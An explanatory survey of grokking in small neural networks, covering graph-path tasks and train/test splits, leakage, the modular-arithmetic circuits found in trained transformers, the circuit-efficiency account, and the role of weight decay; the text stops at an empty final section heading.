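# Grokking and generalisation in small transformers trained on graph-path tasks

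## Graph-path tasks, data splits and what grokking means

Grokking sometimes occurs when a neural network trains for a long time on a small set of examples. The network soon answers all its training examples correctly but still fails on unseen examples of the same kind. Then, often thousands of steps later and with no new data, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs steeply. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported and named the effect in 2022, in networks that learned modular arithmetic. Other researchers have since trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models, on questions about graphs, such as finding a route between two points on a map of one-way connections. How much a good test score means in these experiments depends almost entirely on which facts about the map the experimenter chooses to include in training and which to hold out.

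### Nodes, edges and paths

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way, so the edge A→B allows a step from A to B but not from B to A. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. If a path runs from a source s to a target t, t is reachable from s and (s, t) is a valid pair. Many of the experiments use directed acyclic graphs, in which no path returns to a node it has left.

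A small example graph has six nodes and five edges: A→B, G→B, B→C, C→D and A→F. Node A can reach B, C, D and F; G can reach B, C and D; B can reach C and D; and C can reach only D. That makes ten valid pairs. Five are edges, and the other five need two or three steps. When edges represent pieces of knowledge, such as a person's birthplace or a town's country, a single labelled edge is called an atomic fact, and a fact that follows from chaining two or more edges is called an inferred fact.

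### From a path question to a row of tokens

A transformer works on sequences of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, and in these tasks each node has a token of its own. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, write an example as the source, the target, and then the whole path starting again from the source. The five-edge graph gives ten such sequences:

| Pair | Edges on the path | Sequence |
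|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 1 | A B A B |
| (G, B) | 1 | G B G B |
| (B, C) | 1 | B C B C |
| (C, D) | 1 | C D C D |
| (A, F) | 1 | A F A F |
| (A, C) | 2 | A C A B C |
| (G, C) | 2 | G C G B C |
| (B, D) | 2 | B D B C D |
| (A, D) | 3 | A D A B C D |
| (G, D) | 3 | G D G B C D |

At test time the network receives only the first two tokens, such as "A D", and has to produce the rest. Wang and colleagues accept any valid path as correct, which matters on larger graphs, where several routes often join the same two nodes. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) put the goal first, then the start and the path, and end with a token for whether a path exists. Some of their accuracy figures measure only whether the network gets that last token right. When they assess the route, they distinguish a misstep, which uses an edge that the graph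 lacks (A, F, D), from a planning failure, which follows real edges but ends at the wrong node (A, F).

Both formats are in-weights tasks. All the examples use one fixed graph, and the prompt doesn't list its edges, so the network must store them in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In an in-context task, each example has a new graph, and the prompt lists its edges before the question, as in "A B, G B, B C, C D, A F" followed by "A D".

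### What a small transformer does with the sequence

Suppose the sequence so far is A D A, and the next token should be B. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector, and adds another learned vector for the token's position. Khona and colleagues use vectors of 64 numbers and two layers for graphs of 200 nodes.

Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn every position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the results into shares that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values in those proportions:

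Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. A decoder-only transformer masks out later positions, so each prediction can use only the current and earlier tokens. In the example, the third position, which holds the current node A, can use information from the second, which holds the target D. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, sets negative entries to zero or nearly so, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

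Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the sum over positions of −log p(true next token). If the true next token is B, a probability of 0.5 on B adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. In next-token prediction, the network learns to predict each token from the true tokens before it, even where it would have produced something else. At test time it continues from its own output, so one wrong step at A makes the rest of the path wrong.

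### Why researchers make up the data

It is easy to check whether a question about a generated graph was in the training set, but very hard to check a training set of ordinary text for a question or a close paraphrase of it. Khona and colleagues add that much multi-step reasoning has the form of a walk on a graph. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the arrangements of discs are nodes and the legal moves are edges.

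Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, makes the strongest case for tasks of this size. When a task has only a few hundred possible inputs, the experimenter can test every one, compute the best accuracy a given split permits, and repeat a run hundreds of times. Regularities found in a network of 12,000 weights might not hold in larger ones, so Ootani repeated the experiments with 1 million and 50 million weights. In 144 runs, no network of any size had a final accuracy significantly above the computed limit. An earlier finding about weight decay did not reappear in its original form, even in the smallest network. The tasks stayed tiny throughout, so the accuracy result is evidence that findings transfer to bigger networks, but it leaves open whether any transfer to richer data.

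### Memorisation, shortcuts and grokking

Memorisation means fitting training examples one by one, in a way that doesn't help with unseen ones. For example, a network could store nine of the ten sequences in the table as separate strings and score perfectly on them, but have no basis for predicting the tenth. A network generalises when it answers unseen examples correctly by using something they share with the training examples.

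A shortcut lies between the two, as a rule that is simpler than the intended one and fits many training examples but fails on some unseen ones. For example, "After A comes B, unless the target is F" fits every sequence in the table that starts at A. If we add an edge F→E and keep the pair (A, E) out of training, the rule fails on that pair because it leads to B, from which no path runs to E.

Researchers detect grokking by plotting training and test accuracy against training steps. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), networks with one hidden layer, which are simpler than transformers, learn to combine any two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A random 40% of the 14,400 pairs are used for training and the other 8,640 for testing, so the test contains new combinations but no new elements. The paper defines the memorisation step as the first step at which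 training accuracy reaches 1.0, the grokking step as the first at which test accuracy reaches 0.95, and the delay as the difference between the two. Over twenty runs that differed only in their random seed, every network had memorised the training pairs by step 390, while the median grokking step was 64,050. The grokking step ranged from 27,600 to 160,500, so stopping at step 20,000 would have missed grokking in every run.

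For this reason Ootani treats a run that has not grokked by the end of its training budget as a censored observation, as a medical statistician treats a patient who is still alive when the study closes. When researchers say a network does not generalise, they nearly always mean that it had not done so by the time they stopped training.

The thresholds are conventions. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) compares checkpoints with test accuracy below 0.50 to checkpoints with test accuracy of at least 0.99, all with training accuracy of at least 0.99. Ootani requires test accuracy of at least 0.70 at two consecutive evaluations. Requiring consecutive evaluations matters because, on a test set of 30 items, the highest of some 150 readings can be high by luck alone. When Ootani used each run's peak accuracy instead of its final accuracy, four runs appeared to beat a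 limit that no network can beat.

The curves also reveal little about what happens inside the network, and a sudden rise in accuracy does not prove that the network changed suddenly. A circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation, and one network can hold several at once. Jeong and colleagues separated a memorising from a generalising component in their networks' output and found that the memorising component faded as the generalising one took over. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, likewise saw most weights move smoothly from one solution to the other while the test curve jumped.

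### The weight decay update

Many of these experiments turn on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The usual version belongs to AdamW, the training algorithm that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one step changes a weight θ as follows:

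θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − ηλθₜ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest; m̂ is a running average of recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The middle term therefore moves the weight to lower the loss. The last term is the weight decay, with strength λ. Ootani's standard setting is η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, so weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.03% per step, and a weight whose gradient stayed at zero would lose half its size in about 2,300 steps.

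An older method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to weight decay after rescaling by the learning rate. The two differ in Adam, which AdamW modifies, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂, so weights with large or erratic gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter separated the decay from the gradient term so that it acts on all weights at the same rate.

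### Splits on one fixed graph

In a held-out-pair split, the graph is fixed, the training data covers its edges, and some source-target pairs are held out for testing. Khona and colleagues include every edge of a 200-node graph in the training data as a path of length one. In their basic comparison, they add paths for a fifth of the connected pairs and test on pairleft out of training. The training data must include the edges because if a path from A to D depended on an edge C→D that never appeared in training, a network could find it only by luck, and a low score would be uninformative. Ootani computes the limits that missing data places on test accuracy for addition tables over ten digits. With three of the ten rows wholly withheld, the best attainable test accuracy is 0.14.

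Suppose (A, D) is held out from the five-edge graph and the network is trained on the other nine sequences. At test time, after A D A, the edges allow B or F. This is the only choice on the path to D, because B and C have one outgoing edge each. A network that had stored the edges but ignored the target would therefore be right half the time if it chose evenly. The correct procedure picks a neighbour of the current node from which the target is reachable. The training sequences contain the information needed to pick B, since A→B is a trained edge and G D G B C D includes B as a step on the way to D.

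Wang and colleagues call that second piece of information observed reachability. A node counts as observed for a target if it appears after the start of some training path to that target. For the target D, the observed nodes are B, C and D. A network that solves (A, D) has done more than memorise, because no training sequence begins A D. But it only needs to combine an edge with an observed fact about the target, and does not have to work out that B leads to D from the separate edges B→C and C→D.

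Removing (G, D) from the training set as well leaves only two sequences with target D, C D C D and B D B C D. In their paths, only C and D come after the start. B appears only as a source, never as a step the network had to predict. A leads only to B and F, and neither is now an observed node for D, so a high score on (A, D) would now indicate that the network had derived reachability by chaining. Training on paths of at most two edges and testing on paths of three would leave the same eight training sequences, so on this graph the longer-path split and the harder held-out-pair split are identical. On a large graph, an average over all held-out pairs mixes easy and hard cases, and their proportions can't be determined from the average alone.

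Even then, a single test pair is weak evidence, because the shortcut "B, unless the target is F" gives the right answer in both versions. Detecting the shortcut requires testing other pairs, such as (A, E) in the graph with the added edge F→E.

Holding out a pair also leaves its combinations of edges in the training data. Without (A, D), the path from A to C still runs over A→B and then B→C. To make that combination new, both (A, C) and (A, D) must be held out, because the path from A to D begins with the path from A to C. Experiments on two-step questions therefore split the data by combinations of edges, and they use two tests. In the in-distribution (ID) test, each edge of the unseen combination has appeared in other combinations during training. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, each edge has appeared in training only on its own. Suppose B also has an edge to H. After training on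 A→B→H and G→B→C, A→B→C is an ID question. If training had contained A→B and B→C only as single edges, the same question would be OOD, and a correct answer would show that the network can chain edges that it has never had to chain before. Khona and colleagues do something similar with larger pieces. They join ten small graphs in pairs, train on 35 of the 45 possible orders and test on the other 10.

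Leakage occurs when training gives away part of what the test is supposed to measure. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) point to leakage in Khona and colleagues' design, where the training and test paths overlap, so a network may join stretches it has already seen. The result is still evidence that the network did more than store whole strings, since that alone would not let it join stretches, but it doesn't establish that the network composed the route from single edges.

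Noroozizadeh and colleagues close the gap by using a path-star graph, in which several disjoint paths of equal length leave one central node. The model trains on every individual edge and on the complete paths to some of the end nodes (75% of them in one set of runs). It is then tested on the paths to the remaining end nodes, which share no edges with the complete paths in training. The five-edge graph does not allow this split, because all five of its multi-step paths include the edge B→C. A model tested on (A, D) this way could train only on single edges.

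Reversed edges need a separate check. If the training data treated every edge as two-way and included the sequence D A D C B A, it would contain the held-out path from A to D in reverse. Single reversed edges reveal less of the held-out path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues train on each edge in both directions, because networks that learn "B follows A" often fail to predict what precedes B, but they never include a complete path in reverse. Success in their set-up is therefore good evidence of composition, but not of an ability to invert an edge learned in only one direction.

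### Splits with new graphs

None of these tests shows whether a network could find paths in a different graph. For an in-weights task, we can tell without an experiment that it could not do so unless its weights changed. If F→D replaces C→D in the example, the correct path from A to D becomes A, F, D. But the prompt is still "A D", so a network with the same weights assigns the same probabilities as before. If it had learned to answer A, B, C, D, it will still give that answer.

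Testing on a new graph therefore requires an in-context task, where the changed edge appears in the prompt. A fresh-graph split tests the network on graphs that never occurred in training. Edges stored in the weights don't help with these graphs, so a high score shows that the network applies some procedure to whatever edges it receives. The split must assign each graph, with all its questions, to either training or test. If the five-edge graph appears in training with the question (G, D) and in the test with (A, D), the network has already seen the graph, even though the pair is new.

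Renaming creates a subtler leak. The example's six nodes can be named in 720 ways and its five edges listed in 120 orders, which gives 86,400 different edge lists for the same graph structure. A random split of those lists would put that structure in both the training and test sets, even though no test prompt had appeared in training. The in-context path-star task, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe it, shuffles names and edge order in this way, and all path-star graphs with the same number and length of paths are renamed copies of one another. Success on this task would show that a network can handle new names and edge orders, but the network could still rely on a rule that works only for that one shape.

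To rule this out, an experimenter can remove every test graph that is a renamed training graph, or test on graphs larger than any in training, which cannot be copies. Larger graphs and longer paths also help distinguish a procedure that runs for as many steps as the question needs from one with a fixed number of steps. Low scores on these tests need careful interpretation. If a network learns a separate vector for each position, as Wang and colleagues' transformers do, a prompt longer than any in training includes positions whose vectors were never used in training. The network may fail for that reason alone, whatever it has learned about graphs.

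## Modular arithmetic, where grokking was first measured

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing cells of operation tables. Like a school multiplication table, each has a row for each first number, a column for each second number and the answer where they meet. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 = 13. Each number from 0 to 96 has its own token, and nothing in the token for 13 shows that it is next to 14. The network has to learn how the tokens are related from the filled cells alone.

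Each example consists of five tokens: x, the operation, y, an equals sign and the answer. Only the answer counts towards the loss. The networks had two layers, vectors of 128 numbers and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. In each run, Power and colleagues trained on a random share of the equations and tested on the rest. This is close to a held-out-pair split on a fixed graph, because every test equation is new but both of its numbers usually occur in dozens of training equations.

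### The gap between fitting and generalising

The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the 9,312 entries in the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, as the network assigned less and less probability to the right answers.

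That run shows an unusually long gap. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for it to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, whereas most of their other runs used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. Long delays were also typical only when the training set was close to the smallest size at which a network generalised at all. With more data, test accuracy rose sooner after training accuracy.

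They measured the effect of the training share in most detail on the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, the 14,400-entry task that Jeong and colleagues later used. With around 25–30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, so five such cuts would multiply the training time by between five and eight. Within this range, using less data didn't lower the networks' final accuracy. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to shrink slightly as the data did.

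The networks did not generalise on some tables, even when the rule could be written on one line. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training equations but did not generalise within the step budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. They did generalise on a rule with two cases, "divide if y is odd, subtract if y is even".

### How a trained network adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes once it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the data). Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around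 10,000 epochs.

The network treats numbers as angles. If we place 0 to 112 around a circle, adding b means turning by b places, and passing 112 brings us back to 0. The network does this at several speeds of rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The computation then has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
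2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points into the point for the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute how far c is from the sum:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds these cosines over several values of k. The total is the candidate's logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability.

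Take a = 100 and b = 50, so that a + b = 150. The candidate c = 37 differs from this sum by 113, which makes k full turns, so its cosine is 1 for every k. The network therefore doesn't need a separate operation to subtract 113. Step 2 requires products of numbers that depend on a and b. Attention supplies some of these products because it multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the input.

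In exact arithmetic, a single k would be enough, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines puts its total far below the right answer's. The main network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

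To test whether the network relies on the sines and cosines found in it, the researchers also deleted parts of its computation. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the other components were, if anything, making the predictions worse. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines from the feed-forward layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Four more runs from different random seeds learned the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

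### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except the key frequencies, and it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to answer alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this removal almost intact, whereas answers from the trigonometric circuit are lost.

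| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, training loss and test loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs. The excluded loss rises steadily over the same epochs, which means that the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights also falls. The network is replacing one way of producing the same training answers with another.

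Test accuracy stays low in this period because the memorising circuit still contributes to the logits, and its contribution is mostly noise on unseen pairs. Keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's performance during training, so a usable rule was present before the noise had gone. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorising part and the squared weights drop sharply. Accuracy depends only on which candidate has the highest logit, so a steady shift in the balance between the two circuits produces a jump in accuracy when the right answer's logit becomes the highest on many pairs at about the same time.

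The four other seeds went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times. Both measures depend on key frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network. A version of excluded loss that doesn't use this information, and instead tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the worst case, gave broadly similar curves. This suggests that the choice of frequencies did not create the result. None of these measures predicts when the jump will come.

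### The circuit-efficiency argument

This leaves open why a network that already answers every training example correctly should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, derive the change from three premises:

1. *Two circuits fit the training data.* One follows the general rule and the other memorises, so only the general circuit helps with unseen examples.
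2. *The general circuit is slower to learn.* Early in training, the memorising circuit therefore produces most of the output.
3. *The general circuit is more efficient.* It reaches a given logit with a smaller weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The training loss stays above zero even when training accuracy is perfect. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 still lowers the loss, and the network can do this by making its logits larger, which normally takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises larger weights. Training settles where these two effects balance, and at that point a unit of weight norm reduces the loss more in the general circuit than in the memorising one. Gradient descent can therefore keep the probabilities of the training answers just as high with a lower total norm by strengthening the general circuit and letting the memorising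 one shrink, which also raises test accuracy.

Varma and colleagues checked the logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training set. Gradient descent could adjust only the strength of each table. The simulation grokked when all three premises held. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned at the same speed, it fell immediately. Because the premises were built into the simulation, the result shows only that they are sufficient for grokking. Nanda and colleagues had already found the general circuit in a real network and watched it grow after memorisation was complete, so efficiency was the premise that most needed testing.

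### Critical dataset size, ungrokking and semi-grokking

The general circuit should be more efficient than a memorising one only when the training set is large enough. A circuit that adds correctly needs no change when the training set gains another sum, but a memorising circuit must store one more answer, which takes more weight norm. With five examples, memorising takes little weight norm. As examples are added, the memorising circuit should at some point need more weight norm than the general one. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

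To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 in conditions that isolated each circuit. For the memorising circuit, they used random answers, which a network can only memorise. For the general circuit, they used large training sets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric computation. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks but stayed level in the general ones. The results varied a good deal between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones, so the critical size is better understood as a range than as a single number.

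The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has generalised continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient way to fit the data. The network should then lose its accuracy on unseen pairs, even though it has met no new examples that could overwrite what it learned. The authors call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full dataset, continued on subsets of various sizes, and found a sharp threshold below which test accuracy fell from high to almost zero. As the theory also predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, because the strength changes how strongly training favours the more efficient circuit but not which circuit is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on many of their other tasks.

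Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both and middling test accuracy. The evidence for this semi-grokking is weaker. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with clear semi-grokking; the run they show in detail ended at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. They suspect that many of the semi-grokked runs would also have improved with longer training, which would make those plateaus temporary. The theory allowed for either a mixture or a single dominant circuit, so failing to find semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

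A critical size measured on one addition table can't be applied to another. Fewer than 4,000 pairs were enough for networks to generalise on addition modulo 113, but when Nanda and colleagues trained networks on about 16,000 pairs modulo 401, 10% of the table, the networks memorised the pairs and never generalised. Experiments on two-step graph questions have since challenged the idea that the number of examples determines whether a network generalises.

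The argument has two larger gaps. First, it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step division run used none. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent is itself biased towards the general circuit, though more weakly than weight decay. Second, they do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) offers one answer based on the weight norm, a measure of the weights' total size. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large norm, but test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network that starts with very large weights can fit its data early and reach that range much later. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues regard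 large initial weights as one possible cause of slow learning, but expect a different cause in modular arithmetic.

### When memorising is faster than generalising

If the delay depends on networks learning the general circuit more slowly than they memorise, it should disappear in networks that learn the circuit faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speed of memorisation and generalisation in two-layer transformers of many sizes. They trained on half of the division table for each of ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds per size. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until accuracy on unseen divisions reaches 99%. To measure the memorisation time, they replaced the divisions with the same number of random examples and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.

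Small networks generalised sooner than they could memorise, so their test accuracy did not lag behind their training accuracy. Lack of storage space does not explain this, because networks well above the size needed to store the training answers also generalised without delay. For the prime 113, the training half holds about 43,000 bits of answers if we treat them as random, which would take about 55,000 weights at the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye estimated for their networks. As networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did, until the two took the same time. Near that size, grokking became consistent, which Song and Ye define as some delay in all ten seeds.

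Across the ten primes, the network size at the intersection and the size at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical ordering. Grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than the intersection predicted. The intersection predicted the onset better than either the prime or the estimated storage capacity alone.

These figures concern much milder grokking than the run on division modulo 97. Any positive delay counts as grokking, and near the onset the shortest delay among the ten seeds was often between one and five epochs. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off units, but measured test accuracy without it. This makes memorisation look later relative to generalisation. Scoring the random-data runs without dropout at the end of each epoch cut memorisation times by a factor of two to fourteen, enough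 to move the intersection a long way. The generalisation time and the delay also come from the same test-accuracy curves, so part of the correlation comes from how they are measured.

Song and Ye also made a prediction for larger tables, which avoids some of that dependence. They fitted formulas to both times and extended them beyond the prime 139. The fitted curves stop intersecting at about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), so no network of any size should grok consistently at larger primes. In their experiments, consistent grokking became rarer but still appeared in five combinations of prime and network size at 173, 181 and 191. It did not appear at any size they tried at 193, 197 and 199, although 30 of the 190 runs at 199 still showed a delay. Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar modulo 401, where networks trained on 30% of the table generalised immediately.

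The study also varied the training settings, with less consistent results. It could locate both the intersection and the onset in only 5 of 15 cases when the size of the initial weights changed, and in 19 of 42 cases in a weight decay sweep. In that sweep, adding the intersection did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and the weight decay. The offset also changed from one setting to another. The study therefore gives good reason to treat "slower to learn" as a property of a particular network on a particular task, and not yet as a formula for predicting grokking elsewhere.

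### What a graph task may lack

In addition modulo 113, the sum of any two numbers is one of the same 113 numbers, and even a training set with 30% of the equations includes each number in dozens of them. In a directed graph, many pairs of nodes have no path between them, and a node may have only one edge, which no rule can predict from the other edges.

The efficiency argument changes for in-weights graph tasks because even the general solution has to store every edge, so cleanup can't remove all the stored facts. The general circuit needs no extra weight norm if the extra training examples are new paths over familiar edges, which matches the case of addition. But if the examples include new edges, a larger training set increases the weight norm that both the general and memorising circuits need.

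Modular addition also has one compact rule, which applies the same few operations to every pair of numbers. Paths vary in length, and a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few to chain ten edges in one pass. Many shortcuts are also possible between memorising whole paths and searching the graph properly. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of a sharp transition assumes there are no circuits intermediate between memorising and generalising ones. On a graph task, accuracy might instead rise in stages, or stop rising once the network learns a shortcut that fits all the training examples.

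In-context tasks can also lack a fixed training set. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step. Training and test loss fell together, dropping abruptly as the network learned one digit after another. Grokking appeared only when they limited the network to 700 examples. A network that receives a new graph with every training example may also improve suddenly, but it has no fixed training set to memorise first, so its test accuracy does not lag behind its training accuracy.

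## What weight decay changes

If weight decay moves a network from memorised answers to a general rule, its strength λ should determine how long the move takes. Researchers have tested this by training the same network at different values of λ. With too little weight decay, the network memorises its training data and does not generalise before training ends. A moderate amount produces grokking. With more, the network generalises almost as soon as it fits its training data, and with too much it learns nothing.

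Liu and colleagues produced the first three outcomes in one small experiment. They took a "teacher" network with random weights and trained a "student" of the same shape to reproduce its outputs from 100 examples. The student started with weights twice the usual size. Without weight decay, it fitted the examples but did not generalise. At λ = 0.03 it generalised after a long delay, and at λ = 1 much sooner. When the student started with weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every λ tested, including zero, so in this experiment weight decay mattered only when the initial weights were large.

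### The half-life of a weight

The learning rate η matters as much as λ, because each step of AdamW shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ. If a weight's gradient is zero, nothing opposes the shrinking, and after t steps the weight is

θₜ = θ₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ θ₀e^(−ηλt)

It therefore halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, that is about 693 steps for λ = 1 and about 6,930 for λ = 0.1.

Suppose a network has memorised its data at a weight norm of w₀ and can generalise only once the norm has fallen to w_c. If the training loss is negligible in between, the wait is

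t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

In Liu and colleagues' derivation, halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay before generalisation, whereas doubling the initial weight norm, w₀, adds only one half-life of the norm's decay.

The formula describes how the delay should scale, but it can't predict when a particular network will grok. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 had a half-life of 693 steps, yet its test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 steps, or more than 14 half-lives. Unopposed decay would have shrunk the weights by a factor of about 22,000 by then, leaving the network unable to answer anything. The gradients do not vanish, because cross-entropy loss stays above zero and training keeps rebuilding the weights that produce the right answers. AdamW also rescales the gradients, so even very small ones can cause sizeable steps. The formula also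 depends on w_c, which nobody knows before the run.

### Measured delays

The number of steps to generalisation can be inversely proportional to weight decay, λ, even when the constant of proportionality is unknown. Liu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment at many values of λ and found that this relationship held over about two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds were consistently slower than others, but the relationship held for each seed. In the teacher-student experiment, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was also inversely proportional to λ between λ = 0.03 and λ = 1, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ.

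When they trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights nine times the usual size, the rule held only between roughly λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. Higher values interfered with training. At very low values, the network generalised sooner than the rule predicts. They suggest this may be due to implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training algorithm to favour some solutions over others without any explicit penalty.

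They also manipulated the weight norm directly. In ordinary training on modular addition, the transformer's norm rose during memorisation and then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When they started the network at 0.8 times the usual norm and held the norm there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This is better evidence that the norm matters than a delay proportional to 1/λ, which many mechanisms could produce.

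### Moving along the zero-loss solutions

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training has two phases when weight decay is very weak and the learning rate is very small. The network first follows almost the same course as it would without weight decay, until it fits the data. Then, on a timescale of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, it drifts through other settings that fit equally well, in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights fastest. Time here means the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps, so the drift takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps.

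For example, suppose a model has two weights that start at (5, 1), and the training data require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The loss depends on their sum, so gradient descent lowers both equally and reaches (3, −1). Weight decay then pulls both towards zero, but the loss keeps the sum close to 2, so only the difference between them can shrink. After one half-life the weights are near (2, 0), and they end near (1, 1), the smallest pair that fits the data. The half-life applies only to the part of the weights that the training data leave undetermined, which here is the difference.

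The theorem concerns optimisation and does not show that the smaller solution generalises better, which depends on the task. Boursier and colleagues give an example in which it does. Their model was given half the entries of a 20 × 20 table of numbers that combined three underlying patterns, and had to fill in the rest. It first fitted the known entries with many more patterns than it needed. Much later the surplus patterns faded, leaving the three true ones, and the error on the hidden entries fell.

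*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It proves that, for vanishingly small learning rates and weight decay, gradient descent after memorisation minimises the weight norm among zero-loss solutions. It also derives a formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network changes during this stage. Simulations using the formula reproduce both the delay before generalisation and the learning of useful features.

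Boursier and colleagues' proof does not cover the usual transformer experiment, which trains a classifier with cross-entropy loss. The proof assumes that without weight decay the weights would settle at finite values, but with cross-entropy they don't, because larger logits keep lowering the loss. The theory applies to regression, where the network has to match target numbers.

### The errors that weight decay leaves behind

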